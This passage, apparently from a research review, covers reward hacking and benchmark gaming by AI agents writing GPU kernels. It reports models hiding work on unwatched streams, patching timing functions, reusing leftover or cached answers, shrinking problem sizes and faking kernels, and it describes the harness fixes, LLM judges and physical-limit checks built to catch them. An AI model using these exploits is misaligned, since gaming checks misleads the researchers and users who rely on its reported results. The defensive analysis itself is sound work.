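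Searching many lines at once can also change the answer. In the Holmes regex, `\s+` matches line breaks as well as spaces, so an engine could wrongly match "Sherlock" at the end of one line and "Holmes" at the start of the next. Rebar would detect this only if it changed the count for the benchmark's text.

### Where FRE is faster

Luu sees no reason to replace the Rust library with FRE in general, since the Rust library is faster and thoroughly tested. FRE does better for some uses, though. It has a mode that translates a regex into machine code before searching, which can take several seconds. That is far too long for a short search, but the translation may save time overall in a long one. The mode did well on the held-out tests that repeated a search many times and didn't count the translation time.

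In the follow-up, Luu had an agent build this mode into ripgrep. The modified ripgrep starts searching normally, translates the regex into machine code in the background and switches to that code when it is ready. He tested it on real searches that his coding agent had run. A few very simple, long-running searches ran two to four times as fast. On a representative held-out set of searches suited to this mode, the gain was about 7 per cent. With complex patterns the machine code is often slower, because the Rust library has a clever algorithm for them and FRE's translator falls back on a naive one.

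Luu also had an agent tune FRE's ordinary engine to one set of his searches and then measured it on a later set. After one round of tuning, the engine was 2 per cent faster than standard ripgrep. The gain was small and preliminary, and Luu expected that his data still contained errors he hadn't found. But the test was much closer to his needs than rebar was, because it used the searches he wanted to speed up. The agent couldn't have gained much by memorising individual patterns, since about 94 per cent of them occurred only once.

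Even a small improvement could be worth having on his machine, where one search in a hundred took about a minute or more and the longest took nearly two hours. But a version tuned to past searches may lose its advantage if his coding agent starts searching for different things.

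## KernelBench: false speedups in AI-written GPU code

Luu found FRE's faults by checking one agent's work. KernelBench provides broader evidence because many teams have trained or tested models on it, and several have published the tricks their models found and the gaps in the harness that allowed those tricks to work.

### How KernelBench checks and times a kernel

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) divides its 250 tasks into three levels: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 complete neural networks. Each task consists of a short PyTorch program and a function that generates its inputs. The prompt includes both, so the model can see the exact size of the inputs and how the harness chooses their values. The model then writes a replacement program and chooses which operations to rewrite and which to leave to PyTorch.

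The original harness compares the two programs' outputs on five sets of random inputs. If they match, it warms up the GPU and takes the mean of 100 timed runs, ten times as many as in KernelBench-Verified. The headline score, called fast_p, is the share of tasks on which a model's code is correct and has a speedup greater than p:

fast_p = (number of correct kernels with speedup > p) / (number of tasks)

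When the suite came out in February 2025, models did poorly on it. On its first attempt, DeepSeek-R1, one of the two best, beat PyTorch on 12 per cent of the single operations, 36 per cent of the chains and 2 per cent of the networks. When Ouyang and colleagues let it revise its code ten times using error messages and timings, its score on the chains doubled to 72 per cent.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether five sets of inputs were enough by checking 100 generated kernels with five inputs and then with 100. The verdicts agreed every time, since each kernel that ran was either right on all the inputs or wrong on all of them. This is good evidence that five inputs catch ordinary bugs. It is little evidence that they catch a kernel that relies on how the harness generates its inputs, because every extra input comes from the same generator. A thousand inputs between 0 and 1 would not include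 a negative number, so they would not have caught the 374x ReLU kernel.

That gap seems to have appeared in a later version of the suite. The example task in Ouyang and colleagues' paper draws its inputs from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half of them are negative. The version of the ReLU task that Zhang and colleagues used draws its inputs evenly from between 0 and 1.

The output check must also allow for rounding, because adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different results. Sources disagree about how large a difference KernelBench allows. *The FM Agent* (2025), which describes an agent that wrote kernels for the suite, reports tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001, while Zhang and colleagues give 0.0001 as the default. The default may have changed between versions. A loose tolerance matters most when the correct outputs are tiny, as they were in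 a case from January 2026 described below.

### Work on a stream that the timer didn't watch

KernelBench timed a kernel by placing markers in the GPU's main stream, its usual queue of work, and the GPU noted the time when it reached each one. In outline:

```
place the start marker in the main stream
run the submitted code
place the end marker in the main stream
wait until the GPU has finished all its work
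time = end marker - start marker
```

Code that moves its computation to a second stream leaves almost no work between the two markers. The harness waits for the second stream to finish only after placing the end marker, so the measured time doesn't include that wait.

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write kernels. A program scored each attempt by its speedup, and training made the model more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones. In an early version of the system, 82 of the model's 250 solutions ran work on extra streams that the timer didn't measure, and the measured overall speedup was 18x.

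False speedups in 82 solutions, about a third of the total, were enough to make the overall average of 18x meaningless. If the other 168 had averaged about 3x, roughly what the finished system achieved, the 82 would have needed to average about 48x to produce that figure. Li and colleagues found that changing the prompt wasn't enough to stop this, so they changed the harness to make the main stream wait for any other streams the code has opened before reaching the end marker.

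After this and other repairs, the finished system had a mean speedup of 3.12x and a median of 1.42x. A few extremely fast kernels raised the mean, with a maximum speedup of 120x. Some large speedups were real. One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on the diagonal. The PyTorch version builds the whole diagonal matrix and multiplies by every entry, including the zeros. The model's version scales each row by one number and ran 64 times as fast, mostly because the baseline was so wasteful. Ouyang and colleagues had already seen a 13x gain from the same idea. A very large speedup is therefore a reason to read the code, but it doesn't prove cheating.

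In METR's June 2025 report, o3 tampered with the timing more directly by disabling the wait in its running-totals program. METR found unusually high rates of such behaviour in RE-Bench, its suite of AI research tasks. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a software engineer's account of trying to repeat the findings, identifies the most hackable task as one where a model has to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model, and the resulting model must stay the same.

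### Unfinished outputs and smaller problems

KernelBench's timer also relied on the submitted code finishing its calculation before it returned a result. Users on GitHub found a way around this, which Li and colleagues call lazy evaluation. The submitted code returns an object that looks like a matrix but contains only the two matrices to be multiplied. The object multiplies them and supplies the right answer when the harness compares the outputs, after the timer has stopped.

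Li and colleagues addressed this by checking the output before stopping the timer. The output must be an ordinary PyTorch array, on the right device, with memory that holds data.

Their model also learned to shrink the problem. Each task specifies sizes, such as the number of examples in a batch, and the model wrote code that used smaller ones. Halving the batch roughly halves the arithmetic, so the kernel appears faster although it does each piece of work no more quickly. The harness didn't separately check that the submitted code kept the original sizes. Li and colleagues don't explain how these smaller calculations passed the comparison with PyTorch's output. They added instructions to the prompt not to change the sizes and not to store and reuse old results, which the model had also learned to do.

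Li and colleagues say that nobody can anticipate such tricks before training starts, so they added a second language model to inspect any kernel whose score suddenly jumps. They gave this model the three most similar cases from a growing collection of known hacks. They also capped the reward for unusually high scores so that one result, real or false, couldn't dominate the training. However, the cap also weakens the reward for a true breakthrough such as the diagonal-matrix kernel.

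### Answers left in memory

The original harness ran the PyTorch version first and the submitted kernel straight afterwards. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, noticed that this order could expose the correct output to the submitted kernel.

When a program no longer needs a block of GPU memory, PyTorch usually keeps the block and reuses it for the next piece of code that requests one of that size. It doesn't erase the contents unless the code requests it. The submitted kernel's output could therefore be assigned the block where PyTorch had just stored the correct result. If the kernel then computed only the first half of the output, the second half would still contain the correct numbers when the harness checked it. The kernels mentioned earlier that do nothing could pass for the same reason.

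Baronio and colleagues fixed the problem by running the submitted kernel before the PyTorch version, when memory doesn't yet contain a correct answer for the kernel to reuse.

A similar flaw led to the best-known false claim about AI-written kernels. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system of agents that wrote and refined kernels for about $15 each, according to Baronio and colleagues. Sakana said its kernels ran common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times as fast. It also published the code, and outside programmers tried it within days. One found that a kernel with a huge claimed speedup was about three times slower than PyTorch and seemed to pass the output check by reading PyTorch's own result from memory. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.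 It apologised and said it would revise its paper.

The correction came quickly because Sakana had published its kernels. If Sakana had released only the speedups, outsiders would have had little evidence of a problem except that the numbers looked too good. Its researchers later proposed robust-kbench, a benchmark designed to be harder to game.

### Kernels that do nothing

Some submissions contain a custom kernel but get their answer from PyTorch. Because PyTorch runs at its usual speed, these submissions don't show a very large speedup, but they can still earn a good score.

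Baronio and colleagues' scoring formula shows why. They trained a model called Kevin with a reward of zero for an incorrect kernel and, for a correct one,

S = 0.3 + speedup

A model that copies the PyTorch code gets the right answer at a speedup of 1x and scores 1.3. A correct kernel that the model wrote itself scores only 0.8 if it runs at half PyTorch's speed, and a failed attempt scores zero. Copying is therefore the best strategy for a model that can barely write working kernels. In an early experiment, a small model copied the reference code, inherited it from the original program, or wrote a broken kernel with an instruction to fall back on PyTorch if it failed. Since these copies were often the only attempts with a positive score, training reinforced them strongly.

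The researchers switched to a more capable model and gave a score of zero to any code containing certain PyTorch functions or the commands used for fallbacks. On tasks that chain several operations, the new model still avoided the hard part by rewriting the simple operations and leaving the one that needed the most computation, such as a convolution, to PyTorch.

Baronio and colleagues list this as reward hacking, but the label is debatable. Ouyang and colleagues' prompt explicitly lets a model replace some operations and leave others unchanged, and users benefit if the combined program is correct and runs faster. The behaviour was a problem for Baronio and colleagues because they wanted to teach a model to write difficult kernels, which it can't learn to do by avoiding them.

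*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) describes more submissions that only appeared to do their work in a custom kernel. They turned up while GPT-5 was being trained for Makora, a company that sells kernel-writing tools. One submission had PyTorch do all the work and then passed the result through a kernel that copied it. Another added zero to its input and multiplied by one. In a third, a kernel ran but the program ignored its output. Others defined a kernel that nothing called, or put it in a branch that the program could never reach.

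Their first defence is a program that reads the submitted code without running it. It starts where the harness would start and follows every function name it finds, then the names inside those functions, until no new ones turn up. If it finds no custom kernel, the submission scores zero. This catches a kernel that nothing calls, but it can't catch a kernel that just multiplies by one. It would probably also miss a kernel in an unreachable branch, since the kernel's name still appears there.

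For those cases, Tehrani and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that checks the code for cheating. The judge was GPT-5, the same model they were training, so it may share some of the trained model's blind spots. They also let it report hacks that didn't fit any known category.

With these checks in place, training raised the share of correct kernels from 43.7 to 77.0 per cent. The speedup rose only from 0.73x to 0.81x, measured against PyTorch's compiler, which is often a tougher baseline than PyTorch's default mode. Makora's full agent, which searches through many versions, reached 2.12x.

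### A 104x speedup from meaningless numbers

In January 2026 Wafer, which builds kernel-writing agents, described a failure in its own tests. According to *Case Study* (2026), its agent combined three operations in one kernel for AMD's MI300X graphics chip, and the harness reported a speedup of 104.89x. The last operation was softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1.

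The kernel requested more of the chip's fast shared memory than the limit allowed. Its 16,384 numbers, at 4 bytes each, filled the entire 65,536-byte limit, and it requested another 256 bytes for intermediate results. AMD's software should have rejected the launch, but the version in use launched the kernel anyway, and the kernel returned garbage after 0.020 milliseconds.

The garbage passed the output check because of the tolerance. When softmax spreads a total probability of 1 over 16,384 entries, a typical entry is about

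1 / 16,384 ≈ 0.00006

The harness accepted any entry within 0.001 of the correct value, a tolerance about 16 times the typical value. An output of all zeros would have passed, even under the stricter tolerance of 0.0001.

Wafer's staff became suspicious because the task's matrix multiplication takes about 34 billion multiplications, and no chip of this kind could do them at that precision in 0.020 milliseconds. But the kernel still passed when they reran it through their existing defences. Those defences ran each kernel several times to look for hidden streams, but they compared only the times and threw the outputs away.

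Wafer now also runs a kernel twice with the same input and random seed, and the outputs must match bit for bit. The faulty kernel fails this test because it reads whatever happens to be in memory, which changes from run to run. A newer version of AMD's software also blocks it from launching.

The check would pass a kernel that always returned zeros, since its output never changes. It would also fail some correct kernels, because GPU threads can add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the last few digits of the result.

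Wafer calls the episode reward hacking, though nothing in its account suggests that the agent meant to exceed the memory limit. The intermediate storage was a normal part of computing softmax in parallel, and the agent seems to have miscounted by 256 bytes. A harness that rewards short times will rank a kernel that fails quickly above one that works, as long as the failed kernel still passes the output check.

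### KernelBench-Verified

Researchers had already fixed several of these faults in the harness by July 2026, when Zhang and colleagues published KernelBench-Verified. KernelBench-Verified tested whether current models' kernels would still beat PyTorch with a better baseline and better correctness tests. It covered seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot AI, and all the kernels ran on NVIDIA's H200 chip.

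Zhang and colleagues first removed three tasks whose answer is always zero. One of them caps its numbers at 0 and then limits the results to between 0 and 1, which always leaves 0. For all three tasks, GPT-5.5 wrote code that just returned zeros, with speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x. Like FRE's instant answer for a regex that always matches once, this code is correct for every ordinary input but useless as a measure of speed. No output check could have found the fault, because it was in the tasks themselves.

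The hidden tests use four versions of each input: the original, one with the numbers tripled, one with them divided by 100, and one with their signs reversed. A kernel has to be correct on all four. Reversing the signs caught the most failures, including the ReLU kernel.

The tests change the input values but keep the sizes, partly because Zhang and colleagues consider it fair to write a kernel for known sizes. Testing other sizes also wouldn't have caught the ReLU kernel, which ran a proper ReLU calculation on arrays of any size except the benchmark's.

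The hidden tests caught ordinary mistakes as well as tricks. One kernel written by GPT-5.5 computed a variance by subtracting the square of the mean from the mean of the squares, a mistake programmers have made for decades. The formula is mathematically correct, but when the two quantities are large and nearly equal, rounding errors can swamp the difference. The kernel passed on the original inputs but gave clearly wrong answers on the tripled ones.

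The second change was the TF32 baseline described earlier, which lets PyTorch use the GPU's faster circuits for matrix multiplication. With both changes, GPT-5.5's overall speedup fell from 1.43x to 0.88x. No other model averaged above 0.88x, and the lowest average was 0.47x.

On the single operations, the hidden tests lowered GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.37x to 1.17x, and the TF32 baseline lowered it further to 0.90x. On the chains, the baseline caused nearly all of the drop, and the hidden tests lowered the result only from 0.88x to 0.85x. Many of the single operations involve no matrix multiplication, so TF32 can't speed them up, and they are simple enough for a shortcut like the ReLU kernel's to work.

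Zhang and colleagues don't report how many individual speedups there were before the changes, so it isn't clear what fraction survived. Switching to TF32 cut at least one model's speedup by half or more on 59 of the 250 problems, and the hidden tests rejected at least one model's previously accepted kernel on 35. Six problems are in both groups.

Many speedups survived. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53 per cent of the problems, even though its average speedup was below 1x. One of its kernels computed GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, 8.5 times as fast as PyTorch and passed every hidden test. PyTorch carries out this version of GELU in seven steps and writes the intermediate result to memory after each one. GPT-5.5's kernel reads each number once, does all seven steps and writes only the final result.

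TF32 could make the baseline too strong, since it lets PyTorch be slightly less precise. Zhang and colleagues tested this by repeating the study with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the fast circuits by default. GPT-5.5 then reached an average speedup of 1.63x on the chains. Because multiplication takes less time in 16-bit form, moving data to and from memory between operations takes up a larger share of the total, and a kernel that combines the operations saves more. Some of the difference may come from failures, though, because the average leaves out the chains GPT-5.5 failed to solve. It solved 84.5 per cent of them in 16-bit form, compared with 99 per cent before.

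The result therefore shows that a speedup on KernelBench depends heavily on how PyTorch is configured, not that models can't write fast kernels. Zhang and colleagues helped the models by not using PyTorch's compiler, which would have made the baseline even faster on many of the chains and networks, but they didn't let the models revise their code. Ouyang and colleagues' experiments suggest that feedback would help, though it would also give a model more chances to find what the tests miss.

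### What the judges found among the 453 survivors

The two judges that read the 453 surviving kernels were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The kernels came from five of the seven models. These are the four that the researchers agreed were hacks:

| Task | Model | Speedup | What the kernel did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a prediction error | Kimi K2.6 | 8.3x | Paired predictions with the wrong targets |
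| Running product | GPT-5.5 | 4.3x | Stopped when the product reached zero |
| NetVLAD, which summarises image features | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1x | Used a constant where it should have computed a length |
| LSTM, a network for sequences | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.0x | Started from zeros, not from random numbers |

The first kernel is wrong. It passed because the task averages about a billion random values, and pairing them incorrectly hardly changes the average. The incorrect pairing could be a deliberate trick or, just as easily, an indexing mistake that the test could not detect.

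The running product better illustrates how hard these judgements are. The task multiplies together 32,768 numbers between 0 and 1 and records the product after each one. Within about 150 numbers, the product is too small for the computer to represent and becomes exactly zero. The kernel then stops and leaves zeros in the remaining places. Claude mistakenly objected that this would give wrong answers for inputs of 1 or more. With such inputs, the product wouldn't reach zero, so the kernel would keep multiplying. As GPT-5.5 pointed out, the answer is wrong only if an infinity or an invalid number appears after the zero.

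This kernel is correct for nearly all inputs, but it is much faster when the product reaches zero early, so it is closer to overfitting than to skipped work. KernelBench-Verified can't measure this kind of overfitting because it times every kernel on the original inputs and uses the hidden ones only to check answers.

The other two cases are minor. The NetVLAD constant is exact unless one of the groups in the calculation is empty or nearly empty. In the LSTM task, PyTorch's own version starts from different random numbers each time, and their influence almost disappears by the end of the sequence. The substitution saved about 2 per cent.

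The 0.9 per cent rate reported earlier counts only these four kernels and may be too low. Claude alone flagged eight more, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect simplifications that happened to stay within the tolerance, much the same fault as in the first kernel in the table. Including them would raise the rate to 2.6 per cent. GPT-5.5 alone flagged another 34, mostly for mishandling invalid numbers and similar edge cases, which few people would call cheating. Both judges were also among the models in the study, so some of the kernels they judged were their own.

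To discourage shortcuts on the four tasks in the table, Zhang and colleagues deleted the input generator and the exact sizes from the prompt, leaving only the program and a general description of its inputs, and asked for new kernels. None of the new kernels repeated the earlier shortcuts. Four tasks are weak evidence, however, and the method withholds the exact sizes, which the researchers themselves argue a fast kernel often depends on. Withholding only the input values would avoid this problem, but a model could still hard-code the sizes, as Gemini 3 Flash may have done with its constant.

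## SOL-ExecBench and KernelGuard: screening submissions for impossible or faked timings

Wafer's staff distrusted their agent's 104x speedup because no chip of its kind could have done the arithmetic in the reported time. This check doesn't require knowing how a kernel cheats, and a program can apply it to every submission. NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench, which Lin and colleagues released in March 2026, bases its scores on this check. KernelGuard, a system that screens entries in live programming contests, uses it as one of several defences.

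### The shortest possible time

A kernel has to do its arithmetic, and it has to move data between the GPU's main memory and its processors. The chip can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the hardware limit:

T_limit = max(operations / arithmetic speed, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

Suppose a kernel adds two arrays of 1 GiB each on NVIDIA's H100 chip. It must read both arrays and write a third, which makes 3 GiB, or about 3.22 billion bytes. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 TB/s, so the kernel needs at least

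3.22 × 10⁹ bytes / 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second ≈ 0.96 ms

If the arrays hold 32-bit numbers, the additions take only about a hundredth of a millisecond, so they don't affect the limit. A harness that reports 0.1 ms for this kernel must be wrong, because the data would have had to move at 32 TB/s, nearly ten times the chip's bandwidth. The B200, the newer chip that SOL-ExecBench uses, has a bandwidth of 8 TB/s, which lowers the limit to 0.40 ms.

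Arrays of this size are far too big for the GPU's cache. Smaller arrays may fit, so a kernel can beat the main-memory limit without cheating if an earlier run left its data in the cache. Clearing the cache before each timed run, as Lin and colleagues do, prevents this.

For large matrix multiplications, arithmetic usually limits speed more than memory does. The Stanford lab gives the example of multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100. The 137 billion operations take at least 0.138 ms, while moving the data takes about 0.03 ms, so the lower limit on the runtime is 0.138 ms. This estimate assumes that the chip's matrix circuits are never idle and that each number crosses the memory connection only once. Good kernels usually take longer, so the lab suggests looking closely even at a kernel that only matches the limit.

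Lin and colleagues automated the calculation with a program called SOLAR. It runs the PyTorch version of a task, records every operation and array size, and counts the arithmetic and the data traffic. It assumes a good kernel will keep intermediate results on the chip instead of writing them to main memory. One problem, taken from a language model called Jamba, multiplies two matrices and adds an array to the result. The arithmetic sets the limit at 0.06 ms, since moving the problem's 126 MB of data would take only 0.016 ms.

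SOLAR calculates its limit from the sizes of arrays, not the values in them, so a legitimate kernel can run faster than the limit if the data makes some of the work unnecessary. For example, one KernelBench task multiplies by a diagonal matrix. A count based on sizes would include all the multiplications by zero, so a kernel that skipped them could appear to run faster than is physically possible. Lin and colleagues therefore treat a time below the limit as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the limit, not as proof of cheating.

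### A score that stops at the hardware limit

SOL-ExecBench contains 235 problems drawn from 124 AI models. Its score for each correct kernel depends on the kernel's time T_k, the hardware limit and the time T_b of a baseline program:

S = (T_b − T_limit) / ((T_k − T_limit) + (T_b − T_limit))

If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel scores 0.25 at 200 microseconds, 0.5 if it matches the baseline, 0.67 at 75 microseconds, and 1 if it reaches the limit. A faked time of 10 microseconds would score 5 on a scale that is supposed to end at 1, so the benchmark sends such results for inspection.

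An incorrect kernel scores zero, and the overall score is the arithmetic mean across all 235 problems. Each problem's score is capped at 1, unlike the speedups in a geometric mean, so a single faked result has little effect. Raising one score from 0.5 to 1 lifts the overall score by only about 0.002.

Lin and colleagues tested the score on kernels written by their own agents. A kernel's speedup over PyTorch barely correlated with its distance from the hardware limit (0.10). Some PyTorch versions were very slow, so a kernel could be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as the chip allowed. With PyTorch as the baseline, the median score was 0.732, which means a typical kernel had closed about 63 per cent of the gap between PyTorch and the limit.

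The formula still includes a software baseline, T_b. NVIDIA plans to use its agents' best kernels for this baseline, which it hasn't published and may replace when it finds better ones. In the example above, the score of the kernel that takes 75 microseconds would drop from 0.67 to 0.5 if NVIDIA adopted an equally fast baseline. Dividing the kernel's time by the hardware limit gives a figure that doesn't change with the baseline.

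### What NVIDIA's checks rejected

While the agents were working on the problems, NVIDIA's checks rejected 589 of their submissions, or 14.5 per cent.

| What the code did | Rejected submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated in lower precision than the problem specified | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altered the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Ran work on streams that the timer didn't watch | 100 | 2.5% |
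| Returned cached outputs from an earlier run | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other exploits | 29 | 0.7% |

Python lets a program replace almost any function while it is running, so altering a timing function is easy. These submissions replaced the function that reports the elapsed time with one that returned a very small number. The harness now records the memory addresses of the critical timing functions before it runs a submission and checks afterwards that they haven't changed.

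The hardware limit can't catch every faked timing. Code that controls the clock can report a believable time, and code that hides half of its work may still appear slower than the limit. Lin and colleagues therefore added a specific defence for each known exploit. An LLM judge also reads every submission before it runs, while people review a kernel only when it is a candidate for a new baseline. Some submissions contained machine code disguised as text, which made them unreadable to anyone reviewing the source.

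At least one of the exploits could have been a bug. The code recorded a series of GPU commands to replay during the timed runs, but the recording didn't include the kernel's work. The kernel produced the right answer once, which satisfied the output check, and then each replay did nothing.

The 14.5 per cent is a share of submissions, not of problems or agents, so an agent that submitted the same trick ten times would add ten to the count. Lin and colleagues also don't report how often their checks rejected sound kernels. Such false rejections can be a serious problem for automatic scans. In *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026), a study of agents that repair kernels for AI chips, a scan labelled 12 working kernels as cheats, and a closer reading of the code cleared all of them. The study confirmed only one real violation. The scanner was designed for programs with a particular layout and misread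 some that didn't have it.

### Is lower precision a hack?

Lower precision accounts for 44 per cent of NVIDIA's rejections. Without it, the rejection rate would be about 8 per cent.

The usual trick was to take a problem stated in 32-bit numbers, do the calculation with 16-bit ones and convert the answer back. GPUs multiply 16-bit numbers much faster, and each number takes up half the memory. The output has the right type and is close to the right answer, but the last several digits are unreliable.

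There is a good case for calling this a hack, because the user asked for a 32-bit calculation and received a less accurate result in a 32-bit format. The speedup comes from doing an easier calculation than the baseline did, so it is weak evidence of the code's quality. Such a kernel could even run faster than a hardware limit calculated for 32-bit arithmetic.

However, engineers reduce precision all the time, and much of modern AI depends on it. PyTorch offers the TF32 mode described earlier. *Omokage* (2026), a study of agents that write GPU kernels for scientific computing, takes the opposite position from NVIDIA's table. Under its audit rules, lower precision is always allowed and is "never a reward-hacking finding". The audit instead records which precision the code used, how large the errors were and whether the acceptance test detected any loss of accuracy.

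NVIDIA's policy is closer to this than it appears from the table. Lin and colleagues permit lower precision if the inputs and outputs keep the specified types and the results stay within tight tolerances. But they don't say how inaccurate the 259 rejected kernels were, so some might have been accurate enough for many users.

An error tolerance can show whether a kernel is correct only if it suits the task. Wafer's broken kernel passed because the permitted error was far larger than the correct outputs. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports the same weakness in four of 60 single-operation KernelBench problems in one 16-bit format. On one of them, the harness accepted errors 4,000 times as large as the correct outputs. Kernels that exploited the weakness appeared even though nobody was selecting for speed.

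For most problems, Lin and colleagues set the tolerance by running that problem's PyTorch version many times on random inputs, measuring the errors, and allowing 25 per cent more. Xing, Zhai and colleagues' *FlashInfer-Bench*, a benchmark of kernels for running large language models, keeps the tolerance tight for low-precision kernels but requires only a certain share of the outputs, such as 95 per cent, to meet it. This allows for a few outliers, but a kernel could get one output in twenty badly wrong and still pass.

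Neither method can determine how much accuracy a user needs. A physics simulation that feeds each result into the next step may need more than a chatbot. The dispute would mostly disappear if each task specified a minimum precision and the baseline could use that precision too. Code that went below the minimum would then clearly break a rule, and a kernel would get no credit merely for switching to a faster number format.

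### KernelGuard in live competitions

NVIDIA checked its own agents, but GPU MODE, an online community of GPU programmers, has the harder problem of screening entries to open contests with prizes. *KernelBot* describes the contest platform, where people compete to write the fastest version of a GPU program. The evaluation code is public, so contestants and their agents can study it for weaknesses.

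Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, describe the three-part defence they built for the platform. Fixed rules, initially written by experts, look for suspicious patterns in the code. A physical check rejects times that are impossible on the hardware. An LLM judge with access to tools then looks for hacks that the rules don't cover. When the judge is highly confident it has found a new hack, KernelGuard turns it into another fixed rule.

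The last step saves a lot of time and money compared with having a language model investigate every submission. The platform received 182,798 submissions in 32 days, or about four a minute. A fixed rule costs almost nothing to run and gives the same verdict every time, and contestants who want to dispute a verdict can read the rule. But it matches only the patterns it describes, so a contestant may be able to get past it by writing the same trick differently.

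The physical check is deliberately cautious because a false accusation could deprive someone of a prize, so it will miss any fake that reports a plausible time. In the array example, the limit is 0.96 ms. If the best legitimate kernel took 1.1 ms, a fake that reported 1.0 ms would pass the check and win.

Baslak and colleagues tested KernelGuard in three contests for AMD chips. These were probably the qualifying rounds of a competition for which AMD's *New GPU MODE Virtual Hackathon* (2026) announced $1.1 million in prizes. According to the event's Luma page, contestants had to speed up three kernels between 6 March and 6 April 2026, a period that is also 32 days long.

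Hacks made up 3.45 per cent of submissions (4,889 of 141,800) before KernelGuard was in place and 0.37 per cent (152 of 40,998) afterwards.

Chance can't explain a fall of that size, and KernelGuard probably discouraged some cheating. But both percentages include only hacks that the organisers knew about. Suppose that 4 per cent of submissions were hacks throughout the contests. If the organisers detected 86 per cent of them at first, but only 9 per cent once contestants had learned to evade the detection rules, they would have reported the same fall, so the comparison can't distinguish worse detection from less cheating.

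Other things may have changed during the 32 days, and there was no parallel contest without KernelGuard to compare with. Contestants may have submitted fewer experiments and more finished work as the deadline approached. A few people whose agents submitted the same hack hundreds of times could also account for much of the earlier figure.

The count also depends on the detector's settings. According to PyPI's *KernelGuard* page, the released rules have a default profile and a stricter one that is meant to catch more hacks and presumably raises more false alarms. To estimate how many hacks went undetected, the organisers would need people to read a random sample of accepted submissions. If a sample of 300 contained no hacks, the true rate among accepted submissions would probably be below 1 per cent.

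### Isolated runs and cached answers

Xing and colleagues tried to prevent some exploits by isolating each kernel. FlashInfer-Bench has a mode that runs every submission in its own process. When the run ends, the harness shuts down the process and discards its GPU state, so that no later submission can find a correct answer in leftover memory.

Isolation is slow, so by default the harness keeps one process open on each GPU to handle many submissions. It switches to isolated runs for submissions that keep failing. That helps with crashes, but a submission that cheats successfully doesn't fail, so it wouldn't trigger the switch. Xing and colleagues list isolation and hidden workloads among their defences for the public leaderboard.

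Even full isolation can't stop a kernel from reusing its own answers. A harness normally runs each kernel several times to get a reliable average, often on the same input. The kernel can store the result of the first run and return it in every later one. The output is correct each time, and the later runs take almost no time, even by an accurate clock.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, where a team of agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote kernels for FlashInfer-Bench tasks. The agents could edit only the kernel code, not the harness. In early runs on one task, a mixture-of-experts layer (a part of a language model that sends each word to a few specialised subnetworks), some reported speedups exceeded 1,000x. The harness kept each input at the same memory address between runs, and the agents' code used the address to recognise the input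 and return the answer it had already stored.

In response, the researchers changed every agent's prompt to prohibit recognising inputs, reusing results between runs and other shortcuts tied to particular test data. If a speedup relied on a cache that would also work in real use, the agent had to report both a cold time, measured with nothing stored, and a warm time, measured with the cache available.

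These rules work only if the agents obey them, and nobody on the team reviewed the kernel code. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a system that gives its agents similar instructions but doesn't rely on them alone. It also inspects the code automatically and rejects anything that alters the timing functions or leaves all the work to an existing library. Li and colleagues had found that prompts alone didn't stop the model they trained on KernelBench from exploiting unwatched streams.

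However, outside evidence supports a speedup for Luo and colleagues' final mixture-of-experts kernel. In their own tests, it was about twice as fast as the version in FlashInfer, an established kernel library. The organisers of a contest based on the benchmark measured it separately and found a 1.71x speedup.

Another of their kernels shows why a huge speedup doesn't prove that code is returning cached answers. The kernel, which chooses the 2,048 most relevant earlier words for a language model to consider, averaged 1,101x over PyTorch. In 69 of the 128 test cases, the text was no longer than 2,048 words, so the kernel could select every word without scoring any, while PyTorch's version scored them anyway. This shortcut gives the right answer for any text that short, so users would benefit from it too. In the other 59 cases, the speedups ranged from 107x to 756x, which is closer to what someone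 who works mainly with long documents should expect.

An episode from July 2026 shows how hard it is to prevent caching by technical means. In *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, the AI agent Twinkle describes an entry it wrote for its owner, which briefly led a GPU MODE leaderboard. The task was eigendecomposition, which finds the directions that a matrix only stretches and how much it stretches each one. The entry averaged 1.2 ms, about six times as fast as the runner-up at 7.1 ms. Twinkle's best legitimate solver took 29.9 ms.

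The harness checked every answer mathematically, gave the entry a fresh copy of each matrix before timing began, and cleared the GPU's cache before each timed run. But clearing the cache doesn't delete answers stored elsewhere in memory. The entry also didn't need the matrix to be at the same address, because it identified each matrix by its contents. It read 256 numbers from the matrix and used them as a fingerprint to look up the stored answer. Two different matrices that shared those 256 numbers would have got the same answer, which would have been wrong for one of them.

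A physical check based on memory traffic would probably have missed this too. The largest workload by number of values was a batch of 640 matrices, each 512 × 512. A B200 could read them and write the results in about 0.17 ms, well under 1.2 ms. A limit based on arithmetic would be higher, but it's hard to calculate because the number of operations depends on the algorithm.

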